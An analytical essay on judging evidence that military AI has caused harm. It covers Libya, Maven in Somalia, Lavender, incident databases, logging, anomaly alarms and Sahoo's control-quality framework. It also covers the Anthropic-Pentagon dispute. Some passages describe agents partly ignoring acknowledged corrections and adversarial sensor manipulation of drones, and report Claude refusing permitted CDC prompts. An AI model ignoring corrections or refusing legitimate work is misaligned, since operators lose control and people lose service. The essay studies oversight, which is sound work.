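The most famous claim that an autonomous weapon has attacked people rests on two paragraphs of the 548-page *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), by a UN panel investigating breaches of an arms embargo. In March 2020 Libya's UN-recognised government, with Turkish support, began an offensive against forces led by Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that supply convoys and retreating fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and other loitering munitions.

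The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that can steer itself by machine vision or be flown manually by a pilot. The panel added that the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

The wording is ambiguous. "Find" suggests a weapon that looks for its target after launch, while "remotely engaged" suggests an operator at a distance. The "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or a larger, remotely piloted aircraft made any particular attack. "Programmed" describes the weapons' setup, not what any of them did in flight. A drone that keeps following a target its pilot has already marked also needs no data link in its last seconds.

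The two paragraphs don't give the date or place of any Kargu-2 attack, or state that one killed anyone. A footnote covering the whole account of the fighting cites confidential military sources, the UN mission, two published analyses, the panel's own work and social media commentary. The annex on the Kargu-2 is a one-page infographic. The panel complained that Turkey and other countries hadn't given it full answers about arms supplies.

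Even the date is uncertain. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* suggested March 2020, when the offensive began. In its list of embargo breaches, the panel gives 27 May 2020 as the date it identified the transfer of the Kargu-2 to Libya. The drones may have arrived well before the panel noticed them, but neither of the two paragraphs places an attack in March.

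The report attracted wide attention about two months after its release. KPBS (2021) carried an NPR article that quoted the passage. A New York Times text kept by the AI Incident Database reported that the Kargu-2 was used as soldiers tried to flee. EurAsian Times later wrote that the UN had alleged an attack without "human control", a phrase that appears in neither paragraph.

James Vincent of The Verge, whose article Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, was more careful, pointing out that the panel never stated outright that autonomous drones had killed people. But he also wrote that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" as a result of the drone attacks. In the panel's report, that phrase is the passage's only mention of casualties, and it refers to the Pantsir S-1, an air-defence missile system used by Haftar's side, not to fleeing soldiers.

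Experts disagreed about how much to infer from the panel's report. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies unconventional weapons, told The Verge that the report "heavily implies" the use of machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". He also noted that long-range missiles and howitzers were firing in the same battle, so it would be hard to attribute any death to one weapon. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) also says the report doesn't establish for certain that such systems killed people. McDonald's reading is safer because the panel described a capability and a setting without documenting a single attack.

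Turkey denied the claim. Its defence procurement chief, İsmail Demir, said that Turkish forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. Özgür Güleryüz, the head of the drone's manufacturer, STM, said that an operator presses a button and can cancel the attack any time beforehand. Both men had an interest in denying the claim, and a description of normal procedure can't show what a unit in Libya did. The panel's two paragraphs don't cite the settings in a recovered drone's memory or testimony from the people who launched it, either of which could settle the matter.

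### Why combat video rarely settles it

Footage of a drone attack can look the same whether a person or software is in control. For example, three drones might dive at the same lorry. A pilot steers the first all the way down. A pilot marks the lorry for the second, and software steers the last few hundred metres. The third finds the lorry with its own image recognition. In the video from each drone, the lorry grows until the picture cuts out, and someone filming from the roadside would see the same dive each time. Kallenborn made this point about Libya, arguing that a Kargu-2 attacking autonomously would look exactly like one flown by a person.

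A box drawn around the target in combat footage shows that tracking software was running, but not whether a person or a program placed the box. The attacker's recording usually comes through the radio link, so it stops when the link fails, just as the onboard software takes over.

Specialists can sometimes tentatively infer from a weapon's flight path whether a human or software was steering it. ZALA Aero, which makes the Russian Lancet loitering munition, says the weapon has hit fast-moving Ukrainian naval drones. Ukrainian technical specialists studied the available footage for CSIS and judged that the final manoeuvres looked more like a human pilot's than a program's. But a Lancet operator has said he can switch on an AI aid called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job" on the final approach. Both accounts may be right, because the operator chooses when to use the aid.

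Sources disagree even about how the Lancet generally gets its targets. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe it as a drone that independently identifies them. According to CSIS, a reconnaissance drone finds possible targets, a ground station selects one, and the Lancet receives the coordinates and an image. CSIS's account seems more reliable because it draws on an operator's testimony and on specialists who had studied the footage.

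Video is much more useful when investigators can combine it with a record of the radio link. Suppose a jammer's log shows that a drone lost contact two kilometres from a farm. If the drone then hit a lorry that had been in view all along, it may only have been following a pilot's mark. A pilot could not have marked a lorry that drove out of a barn a minute after contact was lost. Even if the drone hit that lorry, it may not have chosen it, because a simple tracker like the Molniya's might lose its original target and switch to another contrasting object, which would look like a decision to an observer.

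### What makers and armies claim

Manufacturers have reasons to exaggerate. Kronshtadt has advertised swarms of cooperating drones since 2021, but CSIS found no public evidence that the company had fielded any, and the Ukrainian soldiers CSIS interviewed hadn't seen any. Güleryüz, who had stressed the operator's button in the Libyan case, called a new Kargu "fully autonomous" in a 2025 STM press release. That version homes in on radio signals from other drones, so the two statements don't strictly contradict each other, but it would be unwise to take either as a technical description.

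Governments can have the opposite incentive. Ukraine's official position is that it fields no weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, and it supports UN resolutions on the human role in the use of force. In June 2026 New Scientist reported a Ukrainian drone maker's account of a battlefield drone test two years earlier. The developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said the drones had a "Terminator mode". *Line Crossed?* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, reports that ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers.

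Kyiv hasn't confirmed the test. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds that drones operating without a data link may leave no operator log or video feed. In this test the drones reportedly cut the link themselves, so any account of the deaths must come from some other observer. Kokhanovskyy's claim is more specific than anything in the UN report on Libya, and it comes from an insider. But he develops drones, and his government has good reasons not to discuss the event.

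The official statements are harder to interpret because the usual definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what it can do. The Pentagon's version, which Lundgren and Wood quote, applies even if an operator can override the weapon. A UN expert group's definition also depends on what a weapon is "capable of". By that standard, a V2U with a modem and a working target-recognition model would be an autonomous weapon even if a pilot had flown every mission. Recovered parts can therefore help show that a state has autonomous weapons without showing that any of them has ever selected a target on its own.

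### From capability to failure

The Insider reports that Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, has called one attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone using an autonomous system caused civilian deaths. Whether such deaths result from a failure depends on what the drone's operators wanted it to attack. That would be found in their orders and the mission settings, not in the processor or the camera.

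The same gap affects how we interpret the May 2025 attack by seven V2Us. If their software listed people and ordinary cars as targets, the drones may have worked as their developers intended. If it listed only military vehicles, the attack on a place full of civilians looks more like a recognition error. If a pilot redirected the drones through the modem, the pilot may have made the error or committed a crime.

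If a drone's memory drive survives intact, engineers could copy the recognition model from it, run the model on thousands of images of drilling rigs, buses and tractors, and count how often it labels them as targets. Outsiders have never been able to test Maven this way, because it runs on American servers. The test would measure how prone the model is to a particular mistake. To show that the mistake caused a particular strike, engineers would also need the images from the drone's last seconds, which the explosion usually destroys.

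## Comparing many strikes, and the testimony of insiders

Investigators have to compare many strikes, not just examine one wrecked drone, to tell whether a new targeting system makes a campaign more dangerous for civilians. The journalist Shabibi (2026) did this for American strikes in Somalia in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, an investigation that Airwars and The Intercept published together in November.

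### Somalia before and after Maven

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), in the version on Airwars' website, reports that Maven's image-recognition models reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017. Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in the country since 2007, and Shabibi compared the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. The totals below come from *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the investigation by the news site Bot Mutiny. The third row shows deaths divided by strikes.

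| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths tripled, but strikes also more than doubled. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 correspond to the increase in strikes and 19 to the higher death toll per strike. Maven may have contributed to that increase in strikes, since its purpose was to find more targets faster, as Shabibi points out. Commanders may have wanted more strikes anyway.

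Shabibi concludes, more cautiously than the headline, that there is "no evidence, as advocates claim," that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians. The Somali figures don't support that claim, but they don't refute it either, because the toll might have risen even more without Maven.

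### What else changed

A confounder is another difference between the two groups that could explain the result. In Somalia the most obvious one is a change in the rules. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of the country an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also began using private contractors more. According to The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault*, the United States carried out 48 strikes in Somalia in President Obama's eight years and 219 in Trump's first four.

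The rules changed about eight months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes roughly 16 months of strict rules with eight months of looser ones. On 12 November 2017 a strike killed three civilian men who had gone to irrigate farmland. The Intercept (2019) reported that Amnesty International blamed the broader mandate. If Maven had reached Baledogle a month earlier, a before-and-after comparison would have counted those deaths in the period after AI arrived. How far the rules changed is also uncertain. US Africa Command (AFRICOM) disputed a retired general's account of the new standards but wouldn't say what they were, citing security.

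The troops may not even have used Maven at first. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a history of the project by the journalist Katrina Manson, who found that special operators in Somalia thought the software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found that it sometimes spotted people and vehicles they would have missed, although more than half of its detections were wrong. The Army began testing the Maven Smart System for targeting only in 2020, after the second period had ended. December 2017 is therefore only the date Maven was delivered, and the software can't have caused any deaths while it was disconnected.

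The quality of the records may have changed too. Airwars counts both strikes that the United States has declared and strikes that local sources attribute to it, sometimes indirectly. According to New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* (2024), Airwars' total rose from 20 strikes in 2022 to 47 in 2023, but declared strikes rose only from 13 to 15. Airwars noted in thirteen of the 2023 entries that no source directly implicated the United States. New America concluded that such broad criteria limit comparisons even with "prior periods of the same war". Emily Tripp of Airwars answered that the criteria capture underreported incidents, which Airwars then asks AFRICOM to clarify.

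The confusion in 2023 came largely from Turkish drones, so it was probably less serious in the years Shabibi studied. Repeating the comparison with declared strikes alone would be a simple check. The death counts need a similar check. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts the toll of the whole campaign since 2007 at 91 to 167, counting only reports that Airwars grades as fair or that the US military has confirmed. Shabibi's two minimums add up to 104 for four years alone, so they probably include weaker reports. Weaker reports may well be true, but they could have become more common as outsiders paid more attention to the war.

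Official figures are a poor substitute. The US military has confirmed only five civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007. A document obtained by The Intercept (2019) showed that AFRICOM tracked 14 allegations in 2018 and judged two credible. It also suggested that AFRICOM may count every military-age man killed as a combatant. Somaliland Current cites a study of 228 US military investigations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, which found that investigators inspected the site in 16 per cent of cases and interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5 per cent. Outside pressure has some effect, as AFRICOM told The Intercept (2020) that it was reviewing several earlier cases again because of Airwars' submissions.

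Finally, the rise in harm per strike could be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the risk per strike hadn't changed, a difference at least this large between the two rates would still appear roughly a quarter of the time. The rise in the number of strikes is far too big for chance to explain.

### Comparisons that could isolate the AI

The best evidence would be a record, for every strike, of whether a model's detection had helped select the target. Researchers could then compare AI-assisted strikes with others carried out under the same rules, in the same months, at the same time of day and against similar targets. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation of 884 air operations, based on Airwars data, that linked civilian casualties to the rules for authorising strikes and to attacks at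 night, when families are at home. If crews used Maven mostly after dark, researchers who ignored the time of day would mistake the effect of striking at night for an effect of the software.

Without such records, researchers could use the fact that Maven reached different places at different times. They would measure the change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians where Maven arrived (*M*) and subtract the change over the same months in a comparison area without it (*C*):

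$$\text{effect} = (M_{\text{after}} - M_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose the share rose from 14 to 21 per cent in an area with Maven and from 14 to 19 per cent in an area without it. Maven could then account for only 2 of the 7 points, and only if the two areas would otherwise have changed in the same way. The comparison area would need to be one where the rules were loosened at the same time as in Somalia. Iraq and Syria would be unsuitable because Maven arrived there in the same month. But Maven spread to more than 60 sites during 2018, so sites that received it later might be suitable.

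Somalia alone has too few strikes to reliably detect a real rise from one in seven to one in five. Researchers would need nearly 700 strikes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual statistical threshold.

The Pentagon may not be able to supply the missing records. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) describes the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by an American strike in Iraq in February 2024. The strike was part of a wave against more than 85 targets, and Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that month that Maven had helped identify the targets. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent the family a letter of condolence. A spokesperson first told Airwars that there was no indication of AI in the targeting, then that the command had "no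 way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments and reports that they don't examine the targeting technology.

### Lavender

When no statistics separate AI-assisted strikes from others, the people who used the software may be the only source of information. The best-known testimony of this kind concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, published an article by Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, a machine-learning system that rated people in Gaza on how closely they resembled known militants. At one stage it had marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

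According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred cases by hand, found that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of them, and then approved its widespread use. The people it wrongly marked included police officers, relatives of militants and men who shared a militant's name. One officer recalled spending "20 seconds for each target" and having "zero added-value as a human". The officers said they used this time mainly to check that the target was male.

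If the sample was representative, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. That isn't the number killed, because the army didn't attack everyone on the list. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have approved all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The officers' account also suggests that the errors were no surprise. If commanders had measured and accepted the error rate, the system was performing as they expected.

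The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The military thus acknowledged that Lavender existed and held information on suspected militants, so the dispute is about what the system calculated and how far officers relied on it.

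Some later evidence supports the officers on the first point. The Guardian reported that same month on a recording of a 2023 talk in which an Israeli intelligence colonel described using machine learning to find Hamas commanders during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, and added that people made the decisions. According to a commentary by Hudson, Human Rights Watch has since warned that Israel's digital tools in Gaza relied on incomplete data and inexact estimates. Neither source confirms either the 10 per cent or the 20 seconds figure, which come from the officers' testimony. By March 2026 Israel had not officially accepted killing any civilian in an AI-assisted strike, according to Airwars.

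### What insiders know, and how reporters check it

Insiders can describe things that leave no physical evidence, such as how long an approval took or whether anyone had switched the software on. Sometimes AI's part in a strike is known only because an insider disclosed it. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, helicopters hit a vehicle in the nearby village of Barisha. A farm worker named Barakat told NPR that he had lost an arm and his two friends had died. The US military rejected the claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

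Seven years later, Manson's book revealed that Maven had detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander had then called in the attack. Shabibi identifies the vehicle as the one carrying Barakat. The detection was correct, because there was a vehicle on the road. If Barakat's account is right, the mistake was treating three farm workers as a threat.

Insiders who talk aren't a random sample. Officers who go to a magazine anonymously may be more troubled than their colleagues, while those who speak with permission may be prouder of the project. Kraus suggests that Manson may sometimes have received a curated view of Maven, despite hundreds of interviews. In 2021 an American drone strike carried out without Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. One member of the Maven team claimed that they would have lived if the military had introduced its AI sooner. Nobody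 can test that claim, or a claim that Maven caused a particular death in Somalia.

A reporter who grants a source anonymity normally still knows the person's name and can confirm where and when they served. The reporter can then check whether people interviewed separately give the same details. Agreement is stronger evidence if they held different jobs, since six officers from one office could all be repeating the same rumour.

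Documents are better still. In April 2018 AFRICOM announced that a strike in Somalia had killed "five terrorists" and no civilians, but its own secret inquiry later found that a woman and a child were among the dead. The Intercept asked an American drone pilot who had worked in Somalia to read the investigation file, and the pilot said, "It seemed like they did everything wrong." A pilot with that experience can recognise departures from normal procedure that a journalist would miss.

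The inquiry blamed faulty intelligence and rushed, imprecise targeting by a team whose members considered themselves inexperienced, according to The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*. But it found that they had followed the rules of engagement. The strike came four months after Maven reached Somalia, so it falls in Shabibi's second period. Haste and inexperience may explain the strike without any contribution from software, though "faulty intelligence" is broad enough that it could include a software error.

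Reporters can also compare testimony with evidence from the ground. The officers who described Lavender said the army often bombed marked men in their homes at night. If so, casualty lists should include many families who died together. Such deaths would support the officers' account of the bombing, but not their claim that an algorithm had chosen the men.

### AI incident databases

Several public databases collect reports of harm involving AI. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, and its editors group news reports by incident. The Bureau of AI finds cases for its own register through news feeds and the GDELT Project, which monitors news media worldwide. The Bureau added the Barisha strike on 26 November 2026, seven years after the strike and eight days after Shabibi's article.

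That entry, Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, relies on the one article and lists Palantir as the developer. It is doubtful that Palantir developed the part that detected the vehicle. Several contractors supplied Maven's image-recognition models, and the project was still using Google's in Afghanistan in 2019, according to Kraus.

The OECD runs a monitor with AI-generated summaries, which a disclaimer says are not official views. One entry, OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), dated 13 March, states as fact that Maven's recommendations contributed to the attack on the Minab school. Two days earlier, the New York Times had reported that officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* repeats this.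 Insiders later described a larger role for the software, but the entry went well beyond the evidence available in March.

There is no agreed count of military cases in these databases, partly because an entry can be almost any size. OECD's *AI-Driven Targeting in Iran Leads to Civilian Harm and Raises Global Concerns* (2026) covers attacks on more than a thousand targets, while the Minab entry centres on one school. A count of entries can therefore include the same strike twice or treat a thousand strikes as one case.

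A low count would be poor evidence of how often military AI fails. Suppose AI contributes to 200 wrongful strikes in a year, residents or reporters document half of them, and the AI's role becomes known in 2 per cent of those. The databases would gain two entries. If leaks raised that share to 10 per cent, the databases would gain ten entries, even though the systems had failed just as often. The Bureau of AI acknowledges that its records reflect only what somebody has disclosed. Mistakes that analysts catch before a strike seldom reach the news, so the databases miss most of the early warnings that a model is getting worse.

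## Monitoring from inside: logs, alarms and suppliers

Public databases miss the errors that an analyst catches before a strike, but those errors can still leave log entries on the operator's servers. How much anyone can learn from these entries depends on what the operator chose to record.

### What a log needs to contain

Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, suggests design standards that would make military AI log every input with its output. Kwik, a legal researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, compares such logging to the flight recorders on airliners and the recorder in Aegis, the US Navy's shipborne air-defence system.

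In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the ship's Aegis recordings showed that it had been climbing and that the system had measured this correctly. Without the recordings, investigators might have blamed the radar.

For the strike on the drilling rig, a useful log would contain at least these entries.

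| Entry | In the drilling-rig strike | What a reviewer could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | The video frames the model processed | Whether the model repeats the mistake on the same frames |
| Model version | The exact build on the drone that evening | Whether an update introduced the error, and which other units have it |
| Label and confidence | "Rocket launcher", 91 per cent | How often labels with such high scores turn out wrong |
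| Operator's actions | Approval, and any zooming or second view beforehand | Whether the operator examined the picture or relied on the label |
| Times | Detection, approval, loss of the radio link, impact | Whether a person approved the attack before the jamming began |

The model version is easy to neglect because one platform can run several suppliers' models and replace them without changing its own name. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a stronger check than a version number, in which secure hardware could confirm that the model in use has the same code and weights (the numbers it learned in training) as the one evaluators tested. They caution that existing chips may not withstand a well-resourced state that wants to cheat.

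Current records can fall far short of this. Central Command couldn't tell Airwars whether AI had helped select the target in the 2024 Iraq strike. Even a complete record is useful only if someone reads it, and apparently no one read the analyst's 2019 note about the Minab site.

### An alarm for unfamiliar inputs

Staff normally review a log after the strike. A runtime alarm warns the operator while the model is running if an input looks unlike the training data. It is meant to catch distribution shift, such as when a drone first flies over a new country.

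Weitang Liu and colleagues published a simple method, the energy score, in 2020. An image classifier gives every possible label *i* a raw score $f_i(x)$ for the image $x$, and normally converts these scores into percentages. The energy score combines the same numbers differently:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

Here $T$ is a setting that engineers often leave at 1. Familiar images tend to produce at least one high raw score, which makes the energy strongly negative. The software raises an alarm when the energy is above a chosen threshold.

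Suppose a model is trained to recognise only launchers, lorries and tractors. A real launcher gets raw scores of 11, 8.2 and 7.7, and a drilling rig gets 4, 1.2 and 0.7. The percentages depend only on the gaps between the scores, which are the same for both, so the model labels each one a launcher with 91 per cent confidence. The energy also depends on the size of the scores, and is −11.1 for the launcher and −4.1 for the rig. If energies above −7 triggered a warning, the operator would still see 91 per cent for the rig, but also a warning that the model had probably never been trained on anything like it.

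Real images are harder to separate. OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark from 2023, tested the energy score on a standard network trained to recognise 1,000 everyday categories. The area under the curve was about 0.89 when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training images, but only about 0.76 when they were similar. Newer methods do somewhat better, but look-alikes are still harder to detect. A drilling rig with a long tube on a lorry is a look-alike, so a real alarm might well fail to go off.

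If the threshold also flags 5 per cent of familiar images, a unit that handles 2,000 detections a day gets about 100 needless warnings, and its operators may learn to dismiss them. Unfamiliar images don't always get wrong labels, either. The alarm also can't catch a mistake like the one at Minab, which came from an old database entry. That would require a separate check on the age of the intelligence.

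### Why confirmation seldom arrives

To measure a deployed model's error rate, an operator has to find out what was really in front of the camera. A bank soon learns what its fraud detector missed because customers complain about payments they didn't make, but the drilling crew's neighbours have no similar way to report errors to the army.

Armed forces assess their strikes mostly to decide whether to attack again. Kwik summarises research by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who found that the US military devotes too few resources to collecting data after attacks, the data are often incomplete, and the process is slow where access is difficult. Assessments seldom cover the effect on civilians.

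Undiscovered errors make a model look better than it is. Suppose 100 strikes follow a model's labels, 20 of which were wrong. If later inquiries uncover only two of those mistakes, the operator's records will show 98 per cent accuracy when the true figure is 80. Nobody visits the targets that reviewers reject, so the operator doesn't find out whether those rejections were right either. An operator can track indirect measures, such as the share of unfamiliar inputs or how often staff overrule the model. A sudden change in either is a reason to investigate, though a new crew or a change in the weather could also cause it.

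Kwik proposes connecting reports that nobody currently compares, and gives two hypothetical cases. In the first, autonomous drones kill several civilians in a month because the model misreads a local clothing pattern from one angle, but each platoon sees only one accident. In the second, officers under pressure type urgent requests to a targeting assistant built on a language model, and it starts to favour speed over accuracy. Nobody in the army notices until a month later, when a non-governmental organisation (NGO) reports that many of the approved targets were civilian.

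Neither system had changed since its legal review. Most rules for repeating a review, including those in the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, apply when the software, mission, environment or expected enemy countermeasures change. Kwik proposes also reopening a review when users learn something new about an unchanged system. Under this proposal, approval would stay provisional, and units would send reports of harm to each other as well as up the chain of command.

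Commanders would then have to act before they knew the cause. In the clothing case, a platoon commander could ground the drones, use them only after extra surveillance had found no local civilians, or keep them for defence in places without civilians. Kwik thinks it would be unreasonable to check only for distinctive clothes, because the platoons would know who had died but not yet what had triggered the error. The assistant should be suspended at once.

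The approach is sensible, but Kwik illustrates it only with these invented cases. Kwik also acknowledges that armed forces rarely adopt such measures, which take staff, time and surveillance aircraft from other tasks. The approach assumes that users act in good faith. In the targeting assistant example, the decisive information came from an NGO, so even a well-designed internal system may depend on outsiders for accurate information about its targets.

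### Putting a number on human control

Newer systems built on language models can plan, use software tools and work for hours, so an operator has more to monitor than labels. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes an Agentic Military AI Governance Framework for these systems, with six measures, each scaled so that 1 means full control.

| Measure | Calculation | Alert below |
|---|---|---|
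| Interpretation | 1 minus the average distance between what operators meant and what the agent understood | 0.7 |
| Correction | Actual change in behaviour after a correction, divided by the intended change and then by a target | 0.6 |
| Beliefs | 1 minus the largest gap between the agent's confidence and the operator's, as a share of the permitted gap | 0.6 |
| Irreversibility | Share remaining of a budget for actions that nobody can undo | 0.3 |
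| Synchronisation | 1 minus the time since the last confirmed status check, as a share of the permitted time | 0.5 |
| Swarm | Share of agents that respond correctly and follow their last orders | 0.7 |

The overall Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six scores. Below 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2 they must return to base, hold position or power down. Software outside the agent enforces these restrictions so that the agent can't reason its way around them. The system also sends control probes, small and harmless corrections that look like routine commands. An agent that begins to ignore these probes may later resist an important order.

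Sahoo demonstrates the framework on an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. After 23 minutes an enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells the drones to ignore the target. One drone acknowledges the order but makes only 40 per cent of the intended change, and the score drops to 0.58. The commander then resets that drone's beliefs about the target, and the score recovers to 0.86 by minute 45.

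The example converts correction ratios to scores inconsistently. At the start, a ratio of 0.92 counts as 0.92, but later a ratio of 0.4 counts as 0.67. Under the first conversion, the overall score would have fallen to 0.4, the edge of the level at which every action needs explicit authorisation. Using the lowest measure as the overall score is also awkward, because an agent that has used half its irreversibility budget exactly as planned can't score above 0.5 and so would lose permission for the remaining planned actions.

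A trial would quickly expose these problems. Sahoo recognises that the measures need calibration with real data, that they may overload operators and that an enemy could lower the score to paralyse the drones. Checking whether corrections change behaviour is still useful, because a log entry reading "order acknowledged" would have hidden the drone's failure to follow the order.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

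The Patriot air-defence system gave its operators a confident and wrong label long before modern machine learning. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. Britain's defence ministry reported in a 2004 summary of its inquiry that a symbol on the battery's screen had indicated an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, but received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

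The computer had applied its rules correctly. Those rules covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required, so a descending jet could satisfy them. The crew had trained to recognise generic threats, not false alarms. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have identified the Tornado. The inquiry established that the aircraft hadn't answered the query. It couldn't be certain why, but considered a power failure in the Tornado's IFF the most likely reason.

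On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the missile track was false. The battery received an order to make its launchers ready, and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once they were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance in January 2005. It found that identification friend or foe (IFF) had worked poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and that the air-defence systems shared too little information. It also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation, in which crews learned to trust the software. The board recommended giving operators more control. It calculated that Patriot had faced nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000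 coalition aircraft sorties, so even a very low rate of misidentification could kill friendly aircrews.

According to a 1992 report by the US General Accounting Office, American commanders in the 1991 Gulf war left Patriot's portable data recorders unused because they feared the devices might shut the system down. Israeli forces did record data, which revealed a timing error that grew the longer the system ran. The corrected software reached Dhahran in Saudi Arabia on 26 February, a day after Patriot failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers there.

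The 2003 errors were discovered quickly because the victims belonged to the same coalition. Their units knew at once that aircraft were missing, and two governments wanted to know why.

### What a supplier can see on a classified network

An armed force that buys a model may withhold all evidence of a failure from the supplier, the company best able to explain it. Anthropic's lawsuits over its designation as a supply chain risk have produced an unusually detailed official account of this arrangement. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which largely favoured Anthropic, sets out facts that neither side disputed.

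From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Safeguards on the commercial version can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a monitor that recorded a risk score for each prompt and couldn't intervene. The customer held the only record of these scores, and Anthropic couldn't see it.

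Anthropic's contract terms allowed the Pentagon to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court described these terms as a purely contractual limit. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. It also could not see directly how the Pentagon used its AI, so it would probably have learned of a breach only if somebody told it.

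A supplier influences a system mostly before delivery, through training. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency. After Anthropic learned of the problem, it fixed it with its partners and the government. On a classified network, a user might be able to report a refusal to the company but not show it the prompt.

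Anthropic told the federal appeals court in Washington that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them, Axios reports. Such tests can find refusals that testers think to check for, but they are less useful for finding failures that appear only with unfamiliar inputs or after hours of use.

The courts reached opposite results on the designation, partly because they applied different laws. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the California case requires sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". On 25 September the Washington judges held, by two to one, that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulating it, even without a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter the design to block tasks the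 department considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the breakdown between Anthropic and the department. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* reports that the agreement let the Pentagon deploy OpenAI's models on its classified network. According to Fortune (2026), the agreement seemingly lacked the contractual limits Anthropic had wanted. OpenAI's announcement instead described some technical control: the models would run only in the cloud, OpenAI would stay in charge of its safety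 software, and its security-cleared staff would remain involved.

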